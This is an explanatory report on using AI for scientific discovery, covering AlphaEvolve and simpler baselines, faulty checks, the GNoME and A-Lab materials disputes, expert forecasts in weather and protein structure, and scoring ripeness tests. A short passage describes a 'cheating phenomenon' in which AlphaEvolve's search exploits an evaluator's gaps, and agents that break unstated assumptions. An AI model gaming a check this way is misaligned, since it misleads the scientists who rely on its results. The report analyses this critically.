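*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates AlphaEvolve's search with a problem about graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. The task is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating any triangle or four-sided loop. An ordinary search would add and remove lines one at a time. AlphaEvolve instead uses a language model to alter programs that search for graphs. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best graph found so far, and is scored on the best graph it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast checks.

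Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way to place 593 spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. It also found the method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, and a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

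Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too. It again matched the best published results in most cases and improved on them in several. For one inequality, beating the published bound cost a few dollars in language model use. But the team mostly chose problems where the goal is to find an object that scores well, so the success rate doesn't apply to mathematics in general. They think AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

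DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so outsiders can't rerun it exactly. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, took nine of its problems and spent $20 on each. In their better baseline, a language model writes a batch of programs, is given a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and writes another batch. This matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems, though it reached only 438 on the spheres. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a more elaborate open-source system and reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

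These results suggest that much of AlphaEvolve's success comes from having a capable language model and a check that takes little compute, which supports Wei's argument. They also suggest that how the problem is formulated matters more than the search method. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that the search covered more functions, and every method they tried then reached 0.3482.

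Writing an evaluator takes expert work. Georgiev and colleagues say they usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. Both can be true, since a first evaluator is quick to write, but experts may not notice its gaps until the search finds them.

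Georgiev and colleagues call one result of such gaps a "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a valid function must be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tests it at only 1,000 points. The search can then find a function that dips below zero between those points but still scores very well. Kohli describes a similar "specification problem" with newer AI agents, which tend to find solutions that break assumptions the scientists never wrote down.

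Even a sound score may not show that an answer works in every case. For a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, the mathematicians wanted constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers. The evaluator could test only some of those primes, so the mathematicians also needed a proof. In three dimensions, one AI system wrote a proof and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

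### What a faulty check lets through

Suppose a program proposes a million candidates, of which 10 are good, and the check wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. About 10,000 bad candidates pass, along with at most 10 good ones. A candidate picked at random from those that pass has about one chance in 1,000 of being good, even though the check rejects 99% of the bad ones.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. The table assumes that every check passes 1% of bad candidates and 90% of good ones.

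| | Bad candidates left | Good candidates left | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| After one check | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| After two | 100 | 8.1 | 7.5% |
| After three | 1 | 7.3 | 88% |

If half of the first check's 10,000 false passes come from a fault the second check shares, those 5,000 pass again, and about 5,050 bad candidates remain after both checks instead of 100.

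The cheap check should come first, and improving it can save a lot of money. If the first check costs one cent per candidate and the second costs $100, running the first on all million candidates costs $10,000, and running the second on the 10,000 that pass costs about $1 million. Cutting the first check's false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the cost of the second to about $100,000.

A team can estimate how often bad candidates pass by running the check on candidates it knows to be bad, but it needs a lot of them. If none of 1,000 bad candidates passes, the true rate could still be 0.3%, meaning 3,000 of every million bad candidates would pass.

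The rate will probably be higher during a search than in such a test, because the search keeps whatever scores well, including candidates that were lucky. Gideoni and colleagues show this with programs that search for "scaffolds", sequences of language model calls for solving competition mathematics problems. The programs picked the scaffolds that did best over three runs on a set of problems. These scaffolds scored lower on the same problems when the researchers ran them ten times. On new problems, they did worse than simply asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

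### GNoME and the A-Lab

Materials science has had two public disputes about checking results. The first concerns GNoME, a DeepMind program for finding new crystals. Its pipeline, described in slides by Aykol (2024) of DeepMind, proposes candidate structures, filters them with a neural network and confirms those that pass with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation of a crystal's energy. A crystal counts as stable if breaking up into competing compounds would not lower its energy.

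*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. All 2.2 million are stable relative to an existing database, the Materials Project. Kohli estimates that the release was worth 800 years of scientific progress.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), two materials chemists examined GNoME's stable set and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They explain that the DFT calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and perfectly ordered atoms. For instance, GNoME predicts a compound in which terbium and samarium occupy separate positions. The two ions have the same charge and almost the same size, so they would almost certainly mix at random at the temperatures used to make such compounds, giving the same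 structure as a known compound.

Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known analogue for every one. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of all entries had such an analogue, the chance of ten out of ten would be below 5%. About 11% of the 384,870 entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. Cheetham and Seshadri still call the work an exciting advance, but think it needed more expertise in synthesis and crystallography.

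DeepMind's side of the argument is harder to find. Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog and so a weak source, reports that DeepMind points to more than 700 predicted compounds that other researchers have independently made. That is about 0.2% of the stable set, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. Kohli accepts that the promising candidates still have to be synthesized and tested. Few of them have also been checked for any practical use.

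The second dispute concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and heat powders and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software then determines whether the synthesis worked and, if it didn't, changes the recipe. In 2023 the team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which atoms mix at random, which the software had misidentified as the ordered versions it was searching for. They argue that the software should have checked whether any known compound, or mixture of known compounds, explained the X-ray pattern just as well, since a good fit to the target doesn't rule this out.

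The A-Lab team replied in *Nature* with a formal *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The success rate is now a little over 60%, down from 71%. The claim is now that robots can make a requested compound, which is useful but much weaker than the discovery of 41 new materials.

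Both disputes involve atomic disorder that the checks could miss. The A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, which contains no disordered compounds (those with randomly mixed atoms). X-rays often can't distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one if the atoms have similar numbers of electrons. A target that passed the DFT calculation because its atoms were artificially ordered could therefore also pass the X-ray check. A third check with the same fault wouldn't help much, but comparing each X-ray pattern with known disordered compounds would.

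### Making a check cheaper

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. For example, anyone can mark a mathematics competition with an answer key. But an answer key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved, so it helps with training and testing but not with the open problem.

In one of the best known stories about AI in biology, José Penadés gave Co-Scientist, a DeepMind agent that proposes hypotheses, a problem his team at Imperial College London had already solved. The team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between species, but had not yet published the answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts that the agent returned five explanations within two days, with his at the top. He could confirm it at once because his laboratory already had the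 result. A team without that result would have needed many experiments to test the five plausible explanations.

A test suite checks a program by running it on many cases with known results, which is much faster than reading the code. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody included, and a search that optimises the test score may find such programs.

In medicine, researchers use surrogate assays, quick laboratory tests that stand in for the outcome in patients. Gary Peltz at Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates, and the AI agent Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped cells regenerate. The assay tested the drugs without a clinical trial, but it can't show whether they are safe and effective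 in people. Five drugs are also too few to show how much better the agent is at choosing.

Automated laboratories can run more tests in parallel and for longer hours, but they are expensive and suit only some fields. Cells still need time to grow, and reactions still need time to finish. The A-Lab's difficulties also suggest that interpreting a result can be harder to automate than producing it.

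A model can reduce the number of tests needed by giving a confidence score with its output. AlphaFold does this for each part of a structure, so biologists know where to rely on other methods. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads Co-Scientist, told the interviewers that models should indicate when their answers are uncertain. Nobody has yet worked out how to make such confidence estimates reliable for open-ended scientific reasoning.

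*Conjecture Machines*, an essay that draws on interviews with ten DeepMind researchers and engineers, concludes that agents have made ideas and candidate solutions much easier to produce but not to validate, and that this gap is widening in most fields. DeepMind builds such agents and is investing in automated laboratories, and the essay doesn't measure the gap. But its conclusion is consistent with the materials disputes, in which predictions took far less time to produce than to test.

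Mathematics is partly an exception because Lean can check formal proofs automatically. Even so, Thang Luong, who leads a DeepMind project on AI-written proofs, expects "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than people can review them. His team's system pairs a program that writes proofs with one that criticises them in ordinary language, and it solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week.

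A director can compare the number of candidates a field already has with the number it can test. If a laboratory can test 50 compounds a year and has 500 promising ones waiting, a program that generates 5,000 more is of little use unless it ranks compounds better than the chemists do. The institute might gain more by paying for a second laboratory, or for a cheap first test that rules out most of the 500.

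## What experts expected before the breakthroughs in weather and protein structure

A director who wants to know whether a problem is ripe will probably ask people who have worked on it for years. Specialists in weather forecasting and protein structure published their expectations before the breakthroughs in those fields, so their record gives some idea of how far to trust such answers.

### What weather specialists wrote in 2018 and 2021

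In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models* (2018), Dueben and Bauer of ECMWF, the European weather centre, asked whether a learned model could compete with one built on the equations of physics. They built what they called a toy model, which tracked only the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (roughly 5.5 km up), at 1,860 points around the globe. Forecasters often use this height to judge how well a model handles large-scale weather.

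The networks were trained on 67,200 hourly maps. The best one predicted the change at each point from the 9×9 block of points around it. For five days it beat a "persistence" forecast, which assumes that nothing will change, and at first it also beat a very coarse version of ECMWF's physics model. A network that took in the whole globe at once did little better than persistence. None of the networks stayed stable for more than two weeks, and adding surface temperature as a second quantity didn't help.

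Dueben and Bauer called it an open question whether learned models would ever be competitive, but expected them to struggle in the medium range (out to about ten days) and beyond. They gave several reasons:

- Their networks did much worse with time steps longer than an hour, and they thought finer grids would need even shorter steps, for which the standard archives had no data.
- A competitive network would need at least as many variables as the physics model, which has up to a billion.
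- Nothing forced a network to conserve quantities such as mass and energy, so its errors could build up as it ran.
- The climate is changing, which limits how much old data is useful.

In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021), Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues asked whether learned systems could replace the entire forecasting process, including the step that turns scattered observations into a complete picture of the present atmosphere. They thought this "not inconceivable", but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first.

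One of their concerns was that extreme weather is rare. Any one place in Germany has fewer than ten episodes of rain above 25 mm an hour in a decade, which is very little to learn from. They also expected success to depend on building physical constraints into the networks, but they gave no date or probability. They noticed that some colleagues had tried very simple networks, seen them fail and dismissed the whole approach.

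Other specialists were already building such systems. In autumn 2021, Durran's *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* presented a learned global model that tracked six variables and advanced its forecast in 12-hour steps.

### What happened from 2022 to 2026

A year after Schultz and colleagues published their review, Keisler described a weather model in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (2022). He had trained it on one graphics processor in five and a half days, for about $370. The model tracked around 5 million quantities and used six-hour steps, which gave better forecasts several days ahead than three-hour steps did. Keisler imposed no conservation law and was somewhat surprised that the forecasts stayed stable for about six days.

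In his abstract, Keisler calls his model "comparable" to the American and European physics models, but in the caption to his results he says it generally did worse than the European one. The comparison also used a coarse grid and past weather. The starting data could include observations from up to 12 hours after the forecast's start, so he shifted his scores by six hours to compensate.

In November 2022, *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues) reported a system from Huawei that beat ECMWF's physics model. The team trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a seven-day forecast takes seven steps instead of the 28 that six-hour steps would need. Five days ahead, the typical error in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level was about 30 metres, compared with 34 for the physics model and 47 for the best earlier learned system. Lam and colleagues followed a month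 later with GraphCast. They left rainfall out of their main comparison because the reconstruction of past weather they used as the truth has known errors in rainfall.

ECMWF then built its own learned system, AIFS. It began running a single-forecast version on 25 February 2025 and an ensemble version, which makes many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes, in July.

| Date | System | Result against a physics model |
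|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Keisler's model | Generally better than the American model, generally worse than ECMWF's |
| November 2022 | Pangu-Weather | Error 11% lower than ECMWF's for the 500-hectopascal height, five days ahead |
| December 2022 | GraphCast | Error 7–14% lower than ECMWF's for the same height |
| 2025 | AIFS, in daily use | Errors 5–15% lower than ECMWF's for most variables in the medium range |
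| 2025 | AIFS ensemble | Up to 25% better than ECMWF's physics ensemble |

The 5–15% figure comes from ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026). It is better evidence than the research papers because ECMWF is judging forecasts it issues every day, and it also runs the physics model that AIFS outperforms. A second version of AIFS went into operation on 12 May 2026, alongside an upgrade of the physics model. ECMWF reports that the new version also predicts waves and snow cover better than the physics model.

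Dueben and Bauer's expectation about the medium range had therefore proved wrong within about four years. Bi and colleagues quote Schultz and colleagues' line about fundamental breakthroughs and add that the breakthrough came "much earlier than they thought". That isn't quite fair, because Schultz and colleagues had set no date and had asked about replacing the whole process, while Pangu-Weather replaced only the forecasting step.

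### Which doubts proved right

AIFS still depends on the physics model for its starting point, as Dueben and Bauer had predicted for any network trained on reconstructed weather. This causes practical problems, because changing the physics model also changes the data that AIFS starts from. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, which describes the 2026 upgrade, reports that the largest losses of skill were in the Arctic and that training on data from the new physics model recovered some of them.

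Researchers have begun to remove this dependence on physics models. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2025) presents a system that produces forecasts from observations without running a physics model, and it beats the American model on several variables. But the system also learned from reconstructions of past weather that a physics model had helped produce.

The doubt about physical constraints was partly right. Learned models without conservation laws beat the physics model, but *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding physical constraints substantially improved rainfall forecasts. Some of these constraints are as simple as forbidding negative rainfall. ECMWF also lists faults in the learned ensemble, including false traces of rain in deserts and a range of outcomes that is often too wide. Some of the ensemble's temperature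 forecasts high in the atmosphere are worse than those of the physics ensemble.

Extreme weather remains the most serious weakness of learned models. Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Advances and prospects of deep learning*, warned that these models may do badly at or beyond the edge of their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* and found that ECMWF's physics model beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other learned systems on record heat, cold and wind. The learned systems tended to underestimate how extreme the records were. The review *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction* describes a common compromise for heavy rain, in which a network corrects the output of a physics model.

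A weather model with a 10% lower average error can still give a worse forecast on the day of a record heatwave. Specialists in 2018 were too pessimistic about progress overall, but they could have given a funder a useful answer about which parts of the problem would stay difficult.

### Protein structure

The record of expert expectations is harder to interpret for proteins, because many of the best-known statements about how hopeless the problem seemed were made after AlphaFold 2.

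Renaissance Philanthropy gives AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 round of CASP as 92.4 out of 100. That score covers all the proteins in the round. On the hardest ones, which had no similar known structure to copy from, the median was 87.0. Winning scores in earlier rounds were about 40 on the hardest proteins, so comparing them with 92.4, as people often do, exaggerates the improvement.

CASP also scored teams' predictions of which amino acids were in contact. The last column below shows how many of the best team's most confident contact predictions were right.

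| CASP round | Winner's median score, hardest proteins | Correct contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No more than about 40 | 27% |
| 2016 | About 40 | 47% |
| 2018 | 58.9 (AlphaFold) | 70% |
| 2020 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) | |

Contact predictions were improving quickly before the main score moved much. By 2018 the whole field was benefiting, and the two teams ranked behind AlphaFold scored about 52. The proteins differ from round to round, so small differences in score between rounds mean little. Still, AlphaFold's first win partly continued a trend that anyone following the contact scores could have seen.

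Within days of AlphaFold's 2018 result, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote a blog post about it, *AlphaFold @ CASP13: "What just happened?"*. He judged the advance worth about two ordinary rounds of progress. In an article the next year, *AlphaFold at CASP13*, he traced it to two ideas that academic groups had developed over the previous decade: inferring contacts from amino acids that change together over evolution, and using deep networks to find those patterns. After the 2020 round, he told *Nature* that the core problem had arguably been solved and that many researchers would probably leave the field.

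John Moult, who co-founded CASP, recalled in DeepMind's announcement of the 2020 result that he had wondered whether the field would ever succeed. His memory may well be accurate, but a recollection shared on the day of success is weak evidence of what specialists expected. Some of what they had published earlier was much more optimistic. *The Protein Folding Problem*, a 2008 review by Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, described protein folding as "once regarded as a grand challenge" and said that computers could now often predict the structures of small proteins well.

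Hindsight can also make success look inevitable. Kohli wrote in 2026 that protein folding had "all the right ingredients" for AI, including a clear goal and a rich supply of data. But those ingredients already existed in 2018, when, by his own account, the first AlphaFold was not accurate enough to be useful. None of these statements includes both a probability and a date, so nobody can score them properly.

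### Where the sceptics went wrong

Dueben and Bauer drew conclusions about a whole approach from a small example of it, though they said that they hadn't tried every option or meant to compete with a real forecasting system. A weak model's failure shows only that the model isn't good enough. Their trouble with time steps longer than an hour turned out to be a limit of their networks. Keisler's network, which used 78 quantities at each point instead of their one or two, worked well with six-hour steps. If a specialist says that machine learning has already failed on a problem, the director should ask how large the model was, how much data it had and when somebody last tried.

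Weather specialists also assumed too quickly that a learned model would have to respect physics in the way their own models did. They had good reason to care about conservation laws, because numerical models can go badly wrong without them. But a network trained on decades of realistic weather can learn much of the same behaviour from those examples. Schultz and colleagues partly anticipated this, pointing out that ordinary weather models don't conserve everything exactly either, and that some supposed requirements of a good forecast might only reflect habits formed by using those models.

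The specialists also paid too little attention to what their field had already built. ECMWF had its reconstructions of past weather and its scorecard. Dueben and Bauer knew how large the archive was but doubted how much of it was usable. Schultz and colleagues complained that the field had few benchmarks, though they mentioned WeatherBench as an exception. Lam and colleagues later credited benchmarks like WeatherBench with helping learned models advance. Protein researchers had the Protein Data Bank and CASP. In both fields, a newcomer could therefore start training models without first spending years collecting data or arguing about how to measure success.

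This comparison includes weather and protein structure because both fields had breakthroughs. Many experts have correctly said that other problems were not ready, but few people write articles about those cases. These two examples can therefore show how sceptics go wrong, but not how often.

### Forecasts that were too confident

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

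Nine years later, hospitals were short of radiologists. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

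Dueben and Bauer expected too little of machine learning after seeing a weak model fail, and Hinton made the opposite mistake after seeing networks classify images very well. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors and deciding which scans a patient needs. Good results on one hospital's images also may not carry over to another's. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that it usually did worse on images from hospitals that had not supplied its training data.

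Researchers have made similar forecasts since the early days of AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. Simon and Newell were right that chess suited computers, because it had clear rules, a clear objective and a perfect simulator from the start. But the hardware and methods took about 30 years longer than they predicted to become good enough.

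Schultz and colleagues found that several studies had reached overly optimistic conclusions because they split weather records at random into training and test sets, which left near copies of the test cases in the training data. A specialist may distrust a new result because they have seen this happen before.

An institute that followed Hinton's advice would have trained too few radiologists, and one that treated Dueben and Bauer's doubts as final would have missed a way to forecast the weather with much less computing. Specialists in a field tend to know about obstacles that outsiders overlook, and machine-learning researchers tend to know how quickly their methods are improving, but it is risky to follow either without further questions.

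### Evidence from forecasting panels

Famous quotations are a biased sample, since people remember the ones that failed badly. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions more systematically, by asking groups of people the same questions about what will happen by a given date and checking the answers later.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) predicted when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%.

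The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

This supports adjusting experts' estimates upwards for tasks that resemble benchmarks, with a clear score and a quick check. It doesn't justify the same adjustment for a new drug or a radiologist's job. The four questions are also weaker evidence than four independent tests, because one general improvement in language models could produce the same result on all of them.

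### How to question an expert

Asking whether a problem is ripe for machine learning is likely to produce a general impression. The director will learn more by asking what the main obstacle is, what evidence would show that somebody had removed it, and how likely success is by a particular date.

The obstacle should be narrow enough to test. "A network can't take steps longer than an hour without losing accuracy" is more useful than "the atmosphere is too complex." Evidence against the narrower claim might be a learned model that uses six-hour steps and beats the American physics model at forecasting five days ahead. Keisler published almost exactly that in February 2022, so a funder who had written down this test in 2018 would have known to look at the field again nine months before Pangu-Weather appeared.

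A forecast needs to name an event that an outsider can judge. "Deep learning will do better than radiologists" doesn't specify which radiologists, which tasks or who decides. A better forecast, for weather, would be "By the end of 2025, a learned model will have a lower average error than ECMWF's physics model when predicting the 500-hectopascal height five days ahead, over a full year that the learned model was not trained on."

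It also helps to ask for the probability in parts. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that somebody will find a good way to build conservation laws into a network by the deadline. If that happens, she puts the chance of success at 60%. If it doesn't, she still allows 10%. The overall probability is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

An expert who considers conservation laws indispensable would replace the 10% with zero and arrive at 18%. The director should ask separately about the chance of success if the obstacle remains, because the answer shows how sure the expert is that the obstacle blocks success. In weather forecasting, machine learning succeeded with the obstacle still in place.

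The director should ask a specialist in the field and a machine-learning researcher the same questions, and collect their answers before they talk to each other. If one says 5% and the other 60%, comparing their answers to each question will show where they disagree. They may disagree about whether the data are good enough, which a small experiment could settle in a few weeks.

The institute should keep the answers and score them when the dates arrive. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 25% scores 0.56 and one of 5% scores 0.90. One question gives little evidence of anyone's judgement, so it makes sense to include some that will resolve within a year, such as whether a model will pass a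 certain score in the next round of a competition.

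## Scoring the tests against known successes and failures

An institute that scores its experts' forecasts can also score the ripeness tests by applying them to problems with known outcomes. A fair back-test needs a fixed definition of success and can use only what people knew before the attempt.

Suppose success means that a learned system beat the strongest existing method in a blind test or in real use, and that people now use it. A result that meets only part of this definition is a partial success. Each problem gets a yes or a no on Hassabis's three conditions and on the cost of checking:

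- Search space: solving the problem means choosing among more candidates than the existing method can examine.
- Objective: someone could compute a score that experts accepted.
- Data or simulator: a team could start training without first spending years collecting data.
- Cheap check: a team could check thousands of answers without a new experiment for each.

A problem counts as ripe if it gets four yeses. A question mark in the table means a reasonable person could have chosen the opposite answer.

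| Problem, and year of scoring | Search space | Objective | Data or simulator | Cheap check | Ripe? | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 2015 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Protein structure, 2018 | yes | yes | yes? | yes | yes | yes |
| Ten-day weather forecasts, 2018 | no? | yes | yes? | yes | no | yes |
| Plasma control, 2020 | yes? | yes | yes | yes | yes | partial |
| Multiplying small matrices, 2021 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partial |
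| Stable crystals, 2022 | yes | yes? | yes | yes? | yes | partial |
| Gene perturbation, 2022 | yes? | yes? | yes? | yes? | yes | no? |
| Drugs that pass clinical trials, 2020 | yes | yes | no | no | no | not shown |
| Solving fluid equations faster, 2016 | no? | yes | yes | yes | no | mostly no |
| Maximum independent set, 2021 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no? |
| Inverting SHA-256, 2018 | yes | yes? | yes | yes | yes | no |
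| Conversation, 2017 | yes | no? | yes | no? | no | yes |

Go has little practical use, so beating the best human player has to count as success. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis presented all three partial successes, along with weather forecasting, as achievements of AI. The plasma controller worked on a real machine but mainly saved engineering effort. AlphaTensor broke a record, but that doesn't show that anyone uses the new algorithm. GNoME's crystals passed a computational check, but chemists dispute how many are new or useful.

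In 2022, gene perturbation could have passed every test or none, depending on how optimistic the scorer was. *Systema*, a benchmark covering ten datasets, found that simple averages did about as well as established deep-learning methods. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* points to newer benchmarks that favour the large models on some scores, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

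It is also too early to call drug development a failure. Hassabis started Isomorphic Labs to cut drug discovery from years to months, but clinical trials are so slow that building a good record would take many years.

The maximum independent set problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. With 100 points there are 2^100 possible sets, or about 10^30. The score is the size of the set, a computer can generate as many practice networks as needed, and checking an answer takes almost no time. Yet in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) report that neural networks did worse than simple programs that pick the best-looking point at each step and never undo a choice.

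Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023), who built the neural networks, replied that this comparison used only sparse random graphs, where greedy programs should do well. They expect their method to have more of an advantage on dense graphs, and cite their own results on a related colouring problem. *Unrealized Expectations* (2025) later compared AI with classical methods on the same problem.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

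A hit is a ripe problem on which machine learning succeeded, and a false alarm is a ripe problem on which it didn't. A miss is a success on a problem that had failed a test. The table below shows how the count changes as debatable entries are reclassified. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change in scoring | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Right, out of 12 |
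|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial successes count as failures | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Partial successes count as successes | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Gene perturbation and SHA-256 each fail a test | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Weather, fluid equations and conversation pass every test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Each change is easy to defend. Gene perturbation fails on data if one counts perturbed genes instead of cells. SHA-256 fails on its objective if the score has to reward near misses. Weather and fluid equations have a vast search space if every possible state of the air or water counts as a candidate. A language model has a clear objective, predicting the next word, and its training text contains the answers. Someone who knows how the twelve cases turned out can therefore raise the tests' accuracy from 4 to 10 out of 12 without saying anything false.

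These totals should also be compared with those from simply giving every problem the same answer. In the top row, calling every problem unripe would get 8 right, twice as many as the tests do. Once partial successes count, calling every problem ripe gets 7 right, the same as the tests. The tests do better than these rules only after the third row's two changes, both of which draw on what people learned from the failures.

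The condition about search space correctly rejects fluid equations, where machine learning mostly didn't work, but it also rejects weather forecasting, where machine learning did. Without the condition, the tests would accept both.

### Weak baselines in research on fluid equations

The "mostly no" for fluid equations contradicts most published research on them. These are partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change across space and time. Standard solvers work through a grid of cells step by step, as numerical weather prediction does. Finer cells give a more accurate answer but take longer, so many researchers have trained neural networks to get answers faster.

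McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article up to April 2023 that had used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Of 358 possible articles, 82 met their criteria. In 76 of these, the researchers claimed to beat the standard solver. In four they reported doing worse, and in two they reported similar or mixed results.

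McGreivy and Hakim then checked the main claim in each of the 76 articles against two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be efficient for that equation.

Breaking the rule about accuracy makes it easy to get an impressive result. Suppose a standard solver uses a two-dimensional grid, and its time steps can grow in proportion to its cells. Making the cells four times wider leaves a sixteenth as many cells and a quarter as many steps, so the solver does 64 times less work. A network that is only as accurate as this coarse version may run 64 times faster than the fine version but no faster than the coarse one.

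Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 made a fair comparison, and two were doubtful. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the unfair comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. In one case, a thousandfold speed-up fell to sevenfold. In another, a network that its developers had reported as up to a thousand times faster turned out to be ten times slower.

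If 30% of the 60 weak claims survived a fair comparison, as three of the ten did, about 18 would remain. With the 14 fair ones, machine learning would have won in about 32 of the 82 articles, or 39%, compared with the 93% that claim a win. This estimate is rough because the ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems.

The ratings also rest on two physicists' judgement, though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They didn't count the computation needed to generate data and train the network, and including it would make the learned solvers look worse. They left out weather and climate, so their result is no reason to doubt AIFS.

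Anyone who scored this field in 2023 by counting published claims would have recorded a clear success. Counting claims could also have misjudged two other entries in the scorecard, gene perturbation and maximum independent set, where the early claims also looked much less impressive once somebody tried a good simple method.

### Why the scorecard flatters the tests

Hassabis drew his list partly from AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, so we should expect both to pass it. They are also the only two hits in the strictest count, so excluding them would leave no hits.

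The tests are also worded loosely enough for hindsight to affect the scores. If "lots of data" means as much as the successful method turned out to need, every success passes the test. About 170,000 protein structures now look like lots of data because AlphaFold 2 succeeded with them. The first AlphaFold fell short with nearly the same archive, and if AlphaFold 2 had too, people might well have blamed a shortage of structures. The Tahoe-100M dataset has about 600 times as many cells as the protein archive has structures, and may still be too small.

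The score depends just as much on which problems are chosen. People remember Go and protein structure because machine learning succeeded on them, and SHA-256 is on the list because the tests give a false alarm on it. Including two more cryptographic functions designed to resist attack would add two false alarms without revealing anything about science.

Researchers never attempt most of the problems that fail the tests. A funder who follows the tests will reject these problems, and so can't find out which attempts would have succeeded. The list of twelve includes two misses, weather and conversation, because researchers attempted them anyway.

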